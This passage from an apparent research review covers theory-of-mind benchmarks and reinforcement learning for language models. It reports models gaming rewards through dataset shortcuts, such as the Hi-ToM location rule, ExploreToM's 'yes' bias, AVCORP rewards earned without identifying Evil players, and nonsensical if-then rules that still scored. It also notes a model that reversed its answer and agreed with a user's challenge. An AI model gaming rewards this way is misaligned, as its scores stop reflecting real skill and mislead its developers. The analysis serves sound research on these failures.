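GPT-5 was much better at acting than the other three models, although all four did about equally well on the questions. It was also the only model to beat the people in the study at acting. It achieved the goal in 74 of the 102 tasks on which it got a question wrong, so a wrong answer was a poor predictor of whether it could act. Slater and colleagues do not know why, but suggest that the acting version may be closer to what the models were trained on, since developers increasingly train them as agents.

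The tasks are much simpler than real life, since the characters always do as they are told and have no reason to be suspicious. The skill the tasks test is useful in the server case, where showing the user the right lines of the log might correct the false belief better than an argument would. Deception also requires this skill. The models and the people were better at producing true beliefs than false ones, but the difference was much smaller for GPT-5.

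### Knowing what to ask and what to keep quiet

Workplace conversations combine these demands. In *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS Wang and colleagues, 2026), three to five agents each hold part of the information and have to pool it. In one scenario, a manager, a personnel officer and a finance officer plan layoffs. The personnel officer has to explain the company's policy without revealing that a particular employee is on protected leave. Agents can speak to everyone or send private messages.

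The benchmark has 160 scenarios and scores agents on whether they share what they should, ask the right colleague for what they need, get the information quickly and protect secrets. It combines these scores into one number between 0 and 1, and a very low score on any of them pulls the combined score down. Of the six models tested, GPT-5 did best, scoring 0.62 when a second call to the same model analysed what the other agents knew and wanted before each turn.

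Asking was the weakest skill, with scores between 0.13 and 0.32. In about 80% of the failures, the agent never asked for the information. It rarely asked the wrong person or used the wrong channel. o1-preview had a similar weakness in MindGames. An assistant that rarely asks will often choose badly when it is unsure about the user, even if its state estimate is perfect.

YS and colleagues also tested whether keeping track of other minds helps. In one condition, GPT-4o updated a set of notes on what each colleague knew and wanted. To check whether any notes would do, they had it keep equally long notes on its own plans in another condition:

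| GPT-4o | Sharing | Asking | Serious privacy violations | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 0.438 | 0.153 | 9.2% | 0.153 |
| Notes on its own plans | 0.472 | 0.332 | 7.1% | 0.329 |
| Notes on the others' minds | 0.542 | 0.274 | 2.7% | 0.402 |

About 70% of the overall improvement came from keeping notes of any kind. Modelling others accounted for the rest, and for most of the drop in privacy violations, which makes sense because keeping a secret depends on knowing who has already heard what. Modelling others did not help with asking for information. Notes on the agent's own plans worked better there, since an agent has to notice what it is missing before it can work out who might know.

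### Poor mind-reading or poor decisions?

An agent can lose a game because it predicted its opponent wrongly, or because it predicted correctly but chose a bad response. If most losses happen for the second reason, it is misleading to call them failures of theory of mind.

For the older models, some of the best evidence for this objection comes from Riemer and colleagues themselves. They told Llama-3 70B its opponent's next move, so it had nothing to infer. It still lost 0.238 per round at rock-paper-scissors, about three times as much as the learning program, which had to discover the opponent's habit. When the prompt left out the record of earlier rounds, the model lost 1.275 per round, worse than random play. The model therefore had trouble with the game itself, however well it understood other minds.

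The same explanation may apply to other studies. Models needed a single plan that achieved every goal at once when they had to induce beliefs by acting, but they could answer the quiz questions separately. Some of the gap between Claude's two scores may therefore come from the difficulty of planning. In the workplace scenarios, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B lost points partly because they addressed messages to people who did not exist.

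The MindGames result is harder to explain this way. o1-preview planned better than people when it knew the other person's preferences but did worse when it had to discover them, so its weakness was probably in understanding the person. Any test of functional theory of mind would be more informative with a simple control condition in which the agent is told the hidden facts.

A good score is also ambiguous, because an agent can earn one without understanding its opponent. The learning program beats an opponent who always plays rock just by recording which of its own moves win. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define functional theory of mind by the problem it solves, so an agent needs no explicit model of its partner. That definition is reasonable for deciding whether to let an assistant act, but it makes functional theory of mind a broad category that includes ordinary learning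 from reward. Success is better evidence of a model of the other agent when trial and error would be too slow, as in a one-shot game or a first conversation with a new user.

Developers need to know whether an assistant misread the user or decided badly, because the remedies differ. Rewarding correct answers to questions about beliefs might fix misreadings, but not bad decisions by a model that already answers those questions correctly.

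## Whether general reasoning training carries over to minds

Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code could plausibly also teach models to reason about people, because false-belief questions, like mathematics problems, take several steps to work out. If it did, developers would have less need to train models on questions about beliefs. Two studies from early 2026 seem to disagree about whether such training helps.

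### Claude with thinking on and off

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) report the more favourable results in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They gave psychological tests to GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3-mini and Claude. They tested Claude with and without thinking, as it was the only model whose thinking they could switch off. The same scores appear in de Haan's bachelor's thesis from August 2025, *The Impact of Reasoning on LLM performance in ToM tasks*, so all these models are now old.

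In the Strange Stories test, characters lie, joke or speak sarcastically, and the model has to explain why. The Imposing Memory test asks true-or-false questions about nested mental states and plain facts in longer stories. The researchers also wrote new versions of Ullman's altered stories because the originals were public. A model needed both the right answer and sound reasoning to get full marks. It got half marks for coming close, or for correcting itself when asked to explain.

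| Test | Claude, thinking on | Claude, thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Sally-Anne, first and second order | 100% | 100% |
| Strange Stories | 95% | 95% |
| Imposing Memory | 100% | 92% |
| New versions of Ullman's alterations | 71% | 50% |

Thinking made the most difference on the altered stories. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it "nike shoes" himself, and then reads the label. With thinking off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes. When asked why, it changed its answer to toys.

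De Haan and colleagues conclude that the training made models more reliable at finding answers they could already find some of the time, and added no new form of reasoning. The half marks fit this reading, since Claude got at least half marks with thinking off on every altered question it got fully right with thinking on. However, asking "Why?" may have hinted that the answer was wrong, since Claude's second reply began by agreeing that the user was right to question it. The test also has only seven stories, with two questions each.

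Thinking did not help with two of the stories. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is out. Adu should see the flower when he comes back in, but every model answered that he would look on the chest. In its reasoning, Claude called the story a "classic false belief task". De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models fail because they can't picture the room. Claude's comment also fits a simpler explanation, that Claude recognised a familiar type of story and gave the usual answer. The researchers did not test people on the new stories, which may be hard for people too, as Ullman's originals were.

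They also reprint scores that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025. These include results on a paraphrased version of ToMi, a set of Sally-Anne-style stories, for OpenAI models at different settings of reasoning effort:

| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (no reasoning training) | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
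| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

More reasoning effort made o3-mini almost perfect on false-belief questions, but its average score didn't change. It had become more likely to answer as if a character were mistaken, whether or not that was true. o1's average did improve with more effort. A test with only false-belief questions would have shown a large gain for o3-mini and none for o1.

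### Sharpening what a model can already do

The conclusion about answers already within reach comes from research on mathematics. Yang Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes a model more likely to produce solutions that its base model, the version before this training, could already find. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then:

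$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A base model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts (its pass@64). Training that raises its success rate to 50% makes it ten times as likely to succeed on the first attempt but can hardly improve its pass@64. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) calls this an efficiency improvement and reserves "capability expansion" for problems that the base model could not solve in any number of attempts.

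The evidence from mathematics is mixed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model solved 23.5% of them on a single attempt, but all 29 within 64 attempts. However, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training.

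GRPO makes such expansion difficult because the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) addresses this by giving the model a teacher's guidance on a few problems at the edge of its ability, so that some attempts succeed. This raised pass@256 more consistently than ordinary training did. Reinforcement learning therefore often results in sharpening, but it is not always limited to that.

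The same may not hold for reasoning about minds. De Haan and colleagues had no access to Claude's base model, and they recommend that others compare pass@k before and after training. But pass@k is not very informative when guessing is easy. If a story has two hiding places, five random guesses include the right one 97% of the time. Even with the 15 options in Hi-ToM, 64 random guesses include the right answer 99% of the time. A useful comparison would need open-ended questions with many possible answers, or a check of the reasoning behind each answer.

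### Longer reasoning, lower scores

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They tested nine models on Hi-ToM, ToMATO and ToMBench. In each pair below, the first score is for the model without reasoning and the second for its reasoning counterpart:

| Pair | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o3 | 0.607 / 0.747 | 0.822 / 0.817 | 0.797 / 0.818 |
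| GPT-4o / o4-mini | 0.607 / 0.547 | 0.822 / 0.792 | 0.797 / 0.803 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 0.694 / 0.549 | 0.782 / 0.749 | 0.763 / 0.801 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off / on | 0.558 / 0.481 | 0.705 / 0.648 | 0.674 / 0.729 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off / on | 0.586 / 0.680 | 0.732 / 0.714 | 0.754 / 0.775 |

In every pair, the reasoning model did worse than the non-reasoning model on ToMATO and better on ToMBench. On Hi-ToM, o3 scored 0.838 at its lowest reasoning effort and 0.693 at its highest. Effort made almost no difference on ToMATO or ToMBench.

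Removing the answer options from Hi-ToM raised R1's score from 0.549 to 0.691 and that of Qwen3-8B with thinking from 0.481 to 0.629. With thinking turned off, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 0.557 to 0.510. Gong and colleagues found that the reasoning models often looked for reasons to pick an option instead of working through the story.

They argue that long reasoning harms social inference because a model cannot check its intermediate steps as it can in mathematics, and may abandon a correct first impression. This happened at least once in the other study. In one story, a boy spills flour all over a kitchen, and his father comes in and remarks on how clean everything is. With thinking on, Claude considered sarcasm but decided that the father had not yet seen the mess. With thinking off, it got the sarcasm stories right.

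But the results on the three sets do not fit this explanation well. Hi-ToM is the most mechanical of the three, since its answers follow from who was in the room when an object moved, and a model can check each step against the story. ToMBench has more questions about emotions and intentions, where steps are harder to check. If uncheckable steps were the problem, long reasoning should hurt most on ToMBench, yet reasoning models scored highest there.

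### Did the models run out of space?

The limit on output length may be a simpler explanation for much of the damage. Gong and colleagues limited output to 2,048 tokens for every model that allowed it. A token of English averages about four characters, so a model would reach the limit after roughly 8,000 characters. R1's wrong answers on Hi-ToM cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, so many of them may be unfinished, although the researchers don't report how many answers the limit cut off.

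Their other experiments fit this explanation. When they stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking early and made the model answer, its Hi-ToM score rose from 0.481 to 0.706, well above its score without thinking. Qwen3-32B did best on Hi-ToM when they stopped its thinking at 2,000 tokens, just below the limit. Stopping there removes hardly any reasoning but ensures that the model answers. If the limit also applied to o3's hidden reasoning, higher effort would have left more questions unanswered.

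The disadvantage on ToMATO also nearly disappears when the models stop thinking earlier. In another experiment, the researchers ended the thinking once a model had repeatedly written "wait", a word that often introduces another round of checking. Both models then scored only slightly lower than they did without thinking (0.700 compared with 0.705 for Qwen3-8B, and 0.724 compared with 0.732 for Qwen3-32B).

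Each of Hi-ToM's 600 questions comes in two copies with different instructions. In *Beyond Belief Nesting*, You, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the two copies have different official answers for 138 questions. A model that answers both copies the same way can therefore score at most 0.885 overall, and at most 0.77 on fourth-order questions. Gong and colleagues' reported counts imply that they used both copies, so o3's 0.838 at low effort was already close to the maximum. These errors make the scores hard to interpret, but they were the same at every effort level, so they cannot explain why o3 got worse.

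The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. One study used a few short stories, asked for explanations and gave credit for corrections. The other used large multiple-choice sets and apparently cut some models off before they finished. The findings are compatible if thinking helps with confusing stories, but only when the model has room to finish.

### Results on newer models

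More recent results also count against the idea that long reasoning is generally harmful. You and colleagues wrote new questions in which each added mind depends on a different event, to block a shortcut that works on much of Hi-ToM. They tested GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose average scores were:

| How the models answered | Fourth order | Fifth order |
|---|---|---|
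| Directly | 20.0% | 21.9% |
| After a prompt to reason step by step | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| With extended thinking | 60.5% | 57.9% |

Accuracy rises with more reasoning, even on the hardest questions. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the first covers prose and dialogue versions of the stories and the second only prose, but the differences are large. Many errors remain even with thinking. When the models used thinking only to record who had witnessed what, and a program looked up the answer, fourth-order accuracy rose to 83.2%.

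These questions are closer to logic puzzles than to conversation. People who could not reread the stories got only 6.7% of the fourth-order questions right. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a more ordinary inference, from "some" to "not all", which the Rational Speech Acts model explains. They told models that a speaker had said "Some boys play" and asked whether the speaker believes that not all boys play. They kept each model's weights fixed and varied only the amount of reasoning.

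Thinking made 30 of 40 open models less likely to infer "not all" from "some" or "not both" from "or". For "some", the rate fell by 51 percentage points in Qwen3-32B and by 21 in GPT-5. But DeepSeek-V4 drew the inference more often with thinking on.

The researchers stopped Qwen3-8B at different points in its reasoning to see when its interpretation of "some" changed. It took the word to mean "not all" 35.8% of the time with no reasoning, 52.0% after 128 tokens and 1.1% after its full reasoning. After the first 128 tokens, it evidently reasoned about what the word strictly implies. If a user writes "Some of my queries fail", a model that reasons this way may miss the hint that others work.

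Thinking improved inferences that depend more on context. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose by 17.5 points on one set of indirect answers to questions and by 10.7 points on figurative language. So thinking can make a model better at interpreting indirect replies but worse at interpreting what a speaker means by "some".

Better answers may not lead to better behaviour either. *Agentic Large Language Models* concludes that the standard ways of improving reasoning do not reliably make models act better in strategic social situations, although GPT-5 did well in the games described earlier.

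Switching Qwen3's thinking on and off measures the effect of writing out the reasoning, but not the effect of the training that taught the model to do it, because the model has had that training in both settings. To isolate the effect of the training, researchers have to compare versions of a model from before and after it, all answering without thinking. Kou and colleagues did this for the inference from "some" to "not all". The base version of OLMo-3 made the inference 75.6% of the time. The rate was 39.7% after supervised fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, but 78.2% after reinforcement learning on mathematics directly from the base version.

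The order of training also seems to matter. Reinforcement learning lowered the figure from 53.8% to 32.1% in the version of OLMo-3 that had already been trained to think and then gone through preference training. In another model, Tülu-3, preference training lowered it from 46.2% to 14.1%, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then left it unchanged. Reinforcement learning on mathematics therefore does not by itself make a model more literal. It is still unclear whether it makes a model better at false-belief questions, because neither de Haan and colleagues nor Gong and colleagues isolated its effect in this way.

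## Rewarding correct answers about mental states

Researchers can test whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to reason about minds by training it on questions about minds and comparing its scores before and after. False-belief stories suit reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards because the writer decides what each character sees, so a program can check the answers. Since 2025, several groups have trained open-weight models this way, all with at most 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models. Scores usually rose sharply on the kinds of questions used in training, but the researchers disagree about what the models learned.

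### How the training works

In one Hi-ToM story, five people are in a cellar with some corn in a blue treasure chest. Jackson leaves first. Charlotte moves the corn to a green crate and leaves, and then Avery, Liam and Benjamin leave one by one. The question is "Where does Jackson think Benjamin thinks the corn is?" The right answer is the blue treasure chest, because Jackson does not know that Charlotte moved the corn and has no reason to suppose Benjamin thinks it is anywhere else.

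Training on this question works as follows:

1. The model receives the story and the question, with an instruction to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another.
2. It writes several replies, usually 8 or 16.
3. A program checks whether each reply has the right format and whether its answer matches the answer key.
4. GRPO or a similar algorithm shifts the policy towards the better replies.

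In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave each reply 1 point for the right format and −1 for the wrong one. They then added 2 points for a correct answer in the right format and subtracted 2 otherwise. A correct answer in the right format therefore scored 3, a wrong answer in the right format scored −1, and any reply in the wrong format scored −3.

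Once all the replies to a question have the right format, they get the same format reward, which cancels out when they are compared. Only the final answer then affects the comparison, so a reply that carefully works out what Jackson knows gets the same reward as one that correctly guesses the chest.

### Small models that stop reasoning

Lu and colleagues trained five Qwen2.5 models on 3,200 questions, some from ExploreToM and the rest in the style of Hi-ToM up to the third order. They kept fourth-order questions for testing. They also trained the same models by supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers alone, without any reasoning. The table shows accuracy on the fourth-order questions:

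| Model | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 23.8% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 25.2% | 89.3% | 86.2% |
| 3 billion | 27.5% | 88.2% | 92.7% |
| 7 billion | 28.8% | 82.8% | 94.0% |
| 7 billion, long-input version | 17.8% | 94.5% | 93.7% |

After training, even the smallest model did much better than GPT-4o, which scored 46.2% on these questions. However, the smaller models hardly reasoned any more, which Lu and colleagues call "reasoning collapse". The 1.5-billion-parameter model's replies became 88% shorter while its accuracy on the original Hi-ToM questions rose from 41% to 79%. The two smallest models often just repeated the answer or imitated the prompt where their reasoning should have been.

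The 7-billion-parameter models kept writing at length. To test whether their reasoning was useful, the researchers removed its conclusion and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini scored 30.5% without help, 55.8% with reasoning from the 3-billion-parameter model, and 77.3% with reasoning from the long-input model. Some of this benefit may come from leftover hints, since reasoning about where people think an object is located often names the right place before the conclusion.

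Supervised fine-tuning did about as well as reinforcement learning on the fourth-order questions, and better on the original Hi-ToM for all five models. If a model can learn to answer more than 90% of fourth-order questions without writing down any reasoning, the questions probably don't require step-by-step tracking of minds, as they were intended to. The paper's title changed to reflect this. *Social-R1* (Wu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) cites it under an earlier title, which said that reinforcement learning "unlocks theory of mind" in small models. The current title asks whether the tests need explicit reasoning at all.

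Reinforcement learning did have one clear advantage. It left the models' scores on school mathematics unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reduced them almost to zero.

### Higher scores on harder questions

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, tested whether such gains carry over to other question sets. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on each of the seven possible combinations of Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM, then tested each model on OpenToM, which they had left out of training. Before this training, the model scored 59.2% on OpenToM when told to reason step by step. The seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, so the training made almost no difference there.

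The gains did not even carry over to other types of questions about the same conversations. Training on FANToM's two-choice questions raised the model's accuracy on them from 27.0% to 91.5%. But when the trained model had to list all the characters who knew a given fact, it scored 40.9%, slightly below the untrained model's 43.0%. Training only on ExploreToM reduced accuracy on the two-choice FANToM questions to 14.5%.

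The strangest results came from Hi-ToM:

| Training questions | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| First order | 75.0% | 56.7% | 38.3% | 27.5% |
| Fourth order | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| First to third order | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |

Each additional mind should make a question harder, as it generally did for the untrained model. The model trained on the first three orders did better as questions involved more minds, and did best on fourth-order questions, which it had never trained on. Training only on fourth-order questions lowered the model's score on first-order ones by 31 percentage points, although anyone who can follow four nested minds should be able to follow one. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the models had exploited patterns in the way a program generates Hi-ToM's stories,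 but do not identify the patterns.

### The rule that solves Hi-ToM

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found such a pattern after noticing that their own trained model also did better on Hi-ToM's harder questions. The rule is to answer with the object's location when the outermost character, the one the question names first, leaves. In the cellar story, that character is Jackson, and the corn is in the chest when he leaves, so the rule gives the chest as the answer. This answer doesn't depend on what Benjamin saw, and inserting Avery and Liam between the two names wouldn't change it.

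This rule correctly answers 95% of Hi-ToM's questions, and 99% of those at the third and fourth orders, but it is not a correct way to reason about minds. For example, if the question were "Where does Benjamin think Jackson thinks the corn is?", the rule would answer the crate, because the corn is there when Benjamin, the last to leave, goes. But Benjamin saw Jackson leave before Charlotte moved the corn, so the right answer is the chest. The rule can fail whenever an inner character missed something that the outermost one saw. Since it is right 95% of the time, Hi-ToM must contain few questions that expose this failure.

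Rewarding correct answers favours a rule that is right more often than the model's attempts at careful reasoning. If those attempts succeed 80% of the time and the rule succeeds 95%, replies that follow the rule receive more reward on average, so training makes them more common.

The rule can explain why the model trained on three orders did so well at the fourth, but not why the model trained only on fourth-order questions scored 35% at the first order. Following the rule would have given that model the right answer to most first-order questions, so it must have learned something narrower. It may have tended to name a place from early in the story, since the more people a question involves, the more likely it is that one of them left early.

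### An audit of eight question sets

Zhong and colleagues then searched for shortcuts in eight question sets. They gave a language model sample questions and answers from each set and asked it to propose rules that might predict the answers. They wrote each rule as a short program, ran it on other questions from the same set, and counted it as a shortcut if it beat guessing by at least 20 percentage points. They also checked whether surface features, such as an option's length or its overlap with the story, predicted which option was correct.

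Four sets failed the audit:

| Set | Rules | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | Name the place where the object was when the outermost character left. | 95% |
| ExploreToM | For a room, name the only or most prominent one. For a container, name the last one mentioned. | 87% |
| FANToM | For some questions, answer "yes" if the person's name appears in a short extract. For others, reject the option that says the text does not provide the information. | 86% where the rules apply |
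| ToMi | If the question says "really" or "now", name the last container. If it says "beginning", name the first. | 75% |

The ToMi result shows that the audit counts two different things as shortcuts. Naming the last container is the correct way to answer a control question such as "Where is the apple really?", so the 75% doesn't show that ToMi's belief questions have a shortcut. But a model could still earn most of the available reward on ToMi without learning anything about minds, which is reason enough not to train on the whole set.

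Lu and colleagues noticed another bias in ExploreToM. The correct answer is "yes" for 22% of its questions and "no" for only 4%, so a model can get about 85% of the yes-or-no questions right by always answering "yes". The researchers found that these questions interfered with learning and removed them from their training data.

Zhong and colleagues tested the consequences by training models on ExploreToM and then testing them on Hi-ToM. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

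| Training on ExploreToM | ExploreToM score | Hi-ToM score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 43.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 95.8% | 34.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 94.3% | 35.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without reasoning | 96.1% | 34.0% |

All three methods raised the ExploreToM score to about 95% and lowered the Hi-ToM score to about 35%, so the training questions seem to have mattered more than the method. Sarangi and Salam had found a similar drop on Hi-ToM, from 44.4% to 37.1%, after training a model on ExploreToM.

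The audit also changes how to interpret the two earlier studies. Sarangi and Salam trained only on datasets that failed it, so their results are good evidence that those datasets are poor training material, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning can't teach a small model a general skill. Lu and colleagues reported that their models also improved on ToMi, which was not in the training data, but ToMi failed the audit too.

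### Training on questions without known shortcuts

OpenToM, ToMATO and two sets that include video passed the audit. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that these sets may still contain shortcuts that nobody has found. They trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on OpenToM's stories and ToMATO's conversations:

| Training | OpenToM | ToMATO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 67.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on answers | 83.1% | 87.9% |
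| Reinforcement learning without reasoning | 78.7% | 87.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 89.1% | 90.0% |

On OpenToM, reinforcement learning with reasoning beat supervised fine-tuning by six percentage points. The two methods did equally well on first-order questions, but reinforcement learning was more accurate on second-order questions (87.7% vs. 77.3%) and on questions about characters' attitudes (76% vs. 65%).

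The ToMATO result is more relevant to conversational agents, and there the advantage was only about two points. Supervised fine-tuning was slightly better on questions about emotions. ToMATO also still differs from an assistant's work, because the model reads a finished conversation and picks an answer from a list. It never has to infer what its own user thinks during the conversation.

Reinforcement learning with reasoning carried over to other datasets better than supervised fine-tuning did. With training on OpenToM alone, reinforcement learning raised the model's ToMATO score from 67.5% to 70.4%, whereas supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 56.8%. The gain was only about an eighth of that from training directly on ToMATO, which had raised the score to 90.0%. The ExploreToM score rose from 62.0% to 71.0%, but this is hard to interpret because the two simple rules in the audit score 87%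 there.

Zhong and colleagues also tested the trained models on altered stories, much as Ullman had done. They had GPT-5 change a decisive detail, such as "like" to "dislike", so that a different answer became correct. If a model is right on a share $a$ of the original stories and a share $c$ of the altered ones, it must have been right on both versions of at least $a + c - 1$ of the stories. As a share of the stories it originally got right, this is at least:

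$$\frac{a + c - 1}{a}$$

On OpenToM, altering a detail in the stories lowered accuracy from 89.1% to 81.2% for the model trained with reinforcement learning and from 83.1% to 66.0% for the model trained with supervised fine-tuning. Of the stories each model got right originally, the first therefore also got at least 79% right after the change, and the second at least 59%. A model that ignored the altered detail could not get both versions right, so reinforcement learning had made the answers depend more on the story than supervised fine-tuning had.

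The comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning itself was responsible for the advantage. On OpenToM, reinforcement learning without reasoning did worse than supervised fine-tuning. It did better only when the model reasoned before answering, which the supervised model had not learned to do. Supervised fine-tuning on well-written reasoning might have done just as well. Zhong and colleagues left this comparison out because such reasoning is expensive to collect and because they wanted both methods to learn from the same information.

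Wu and colleagues provide stronger evidence that rewarding correct answers can have wider benefits. They had experts write 800 difficult questions with misleading details. People scored almost 90% on these questions, and the reasoning model o3 scored 59%. They then trained Qwen3-8B on 700 of them. With rewards that did not assess the reasoning, its accuracy on SimpleToM, which was not part of the training, rose from 61.8% to 94.3%. SimpleToM includes a question about whether Mary will pay for the moldy chips, so the model seems to have become better at predicting what people will do from what they know. Its Hi-ToM score rose from 55.0% to 62.3%, but its score on a test about white lies rose only from 46.6% to 48.6%.

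### Rewarding the reasoning as well

Training that has nothing to do with minds can also make models rely less on their reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained small models on 40 kinds of puzzles and rewarded only the final answers. They cut the reasoning short at different points to see whether the model had already settled on its answer. In 19 of the 40 tasks, the reasoning had less influence on the answer after training than before. For tasks where the reasoning ended up with little influence and was too vague for another model to follow, training the model to answer directly worked about as well.

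Comparing training with and without reasoning is therefore a useful check of how much reasoning helps with a question set. Zhong and colleagues found that reasoning raised the model's score by ten percentage points on OpenToM and three on ToMATO, but lowered it by two on ExploreToM.

Yu and colleagues found two remedies. One was supervised fine-tuning on as few as 64 examples of good reasoning before reinforcement learning. The other was an extra reward for reasoning that affects the answer or lets another model work it out, which made the reasoning more useful without reducing accuracy.

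Wu and colleagues applied a similar idea to reasoning about people. In their full method, GPT-4o checks that the reasoning goes from noticing social cues to interpreting them, then to working out the character's goals, and only then to choosing an answer. A separate reward model scores whether each of these steps is right, and a formula penalizes repetition and excessive length. The table shows average accuracy over eight question sets:

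| Model | Before training | Answer rewards only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58.2% | 63.3% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.8% | 70.0% | 72.7% |

Answer rewards account for about half of the smaller model's total gain and four-fifths of the larger model's. This fits the finding by Lu and colleagues that small models are more likely to neglect their reasoning when only the answer is rewarded.

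One question shows what the additional rewards can change. A robot called Grimmo lives underground and has never seen the sky or a human. It stretches out its arms and spins, and the story compares this to a dancer's twirl. The model has to say what Grimmo might be imitating. After training with answer rewards only, the 8-billion-parameter model leaned towards a dancer, which matches the story's wording. With the full method, it chose a glowing mushroom spinning in the wind, the only option Grimmo could have seen.

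The drawback is that the reward no longer comes from a simple program. The model that scores the steps matched human experts' choices in 87.5% of the answer pairs they compared, so it sometimes gives the worse reasoning a higher score. Longer training could teach the policy to exploit these errors.

*Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) describes a less resource-intensive approach, in which the model writes a single if-then rule before answering. The rule connects what a character sees or believes with what the character does. For example, if Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, then she will use it to make the latte. Accuracy averaged 74.2% with these rules across five Qwen2.5 models and four question sets, compared with 67.0% when the models learned to reason freely.

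Most of this advantage came from fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Oh and colleagues fine-tuned the rule-writing models on up to 100 examples from each set, with rules written by GPT-5 mini, but did not prepare the models that reasoned freely. When the rule-writing models skipped this step too, their advantage shrank to 0.8 percentage points. The two largest models also gained only 0.3 and 1.1 points on BigToM, where the idea should matter most because the researchers chose that set partly to test the step from belief to action.

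To compute the reward, a program checks that the rule contains the word "if" followed by some text, and that the final answer is correct. It does not check whether the rule is true or even makes sense. In one story, Noah leaves before Hannah moves a sweater out of a bucket, and the model has to say where he will look for it. The smallest model answered correctly, but its rule was "If Noah enters the patio, he will enter the bucket." GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell when the researchers gave it rules from the smallest models.

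Free reasoning had the same problem. A 14-billion-parameter model answered the question about the corn correctly, but its reasoning claimed that Benjamin had entered the cellar after Charlotte moved the corn, when he was there from the start. It then assumed that Jackson would expect Benjamin to agree with him, which amounts to the Hi-ToM shortcut. Because the answer was right, this reply would receive the same reward as one with flawless reasoning.

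*AVCORP* (2026) reports this difficulty in a game where some players are secretly Evil. Its first rewards were for filling in every part of a statement about the other players, such as a judgment of whether each one was Good or Evil. Models could earn the maximum on some of these rewards without identifying a single Evil player, so the paper replaced them with rewards that compare the judgments with the players' true roles.

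A program can sometimes check an intermediate step in the same way. Zhong and colleagues noticed that their model often confused whose thoughts a question was about, so they added a reward for correctly naming, at each level of nesting, who is thinking and whom the thought is about. This raised accuracy from 89.1% to 90.6% on OpenToM and from 90.0% to 91.9% on ToMATO. The gains are small, but the model cannot easily earn the reward with an empty phrase because the names have to be right.

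### What a right answer can stand in for

A correct answer is good evidence of sound reasoning when no easier method would have produced it, which depends on the whole set of questions. Suppose developers write training stories about users who report that a server is down, and the user is mistaken in nine out of ten. A model that always answers "the user is wrong" earns an average reward of 0.9, more than a model that reasons about each user and is right 85% of the time. If only half of the users are mistaken, the fixed answer earns 0.5 and reasoning is better. But the model may still learn a different shortcut if the stories contain one, such as mistaken users always writing shorter messages.

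The answer key also has to be right. Hi-ToM's key contains the contradictions that You and colleagues found, so a model that trains on it may be rewarded for a wrong answer. In a test, errors in the key only make the scores less accurate, but training on them reinforces the wrong answers.

Developers usually can't check a model's answer about what a real user believes, such as the person asking for a restart. In a story, the author can set the relevant facts, for example that Jackson left before Charlotte moved the corn. Developers could ask users afterwards, but people may not remember what they thought, or may never have put it into words. Developers could also train on invented users and hope that the skill carries over to real ones. The small gains from OpenToM to ToMATO are a reason for caution, but the large gain on SimpleToM suggests that varied, carefully written questions would make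 the skill more likely to carry over.

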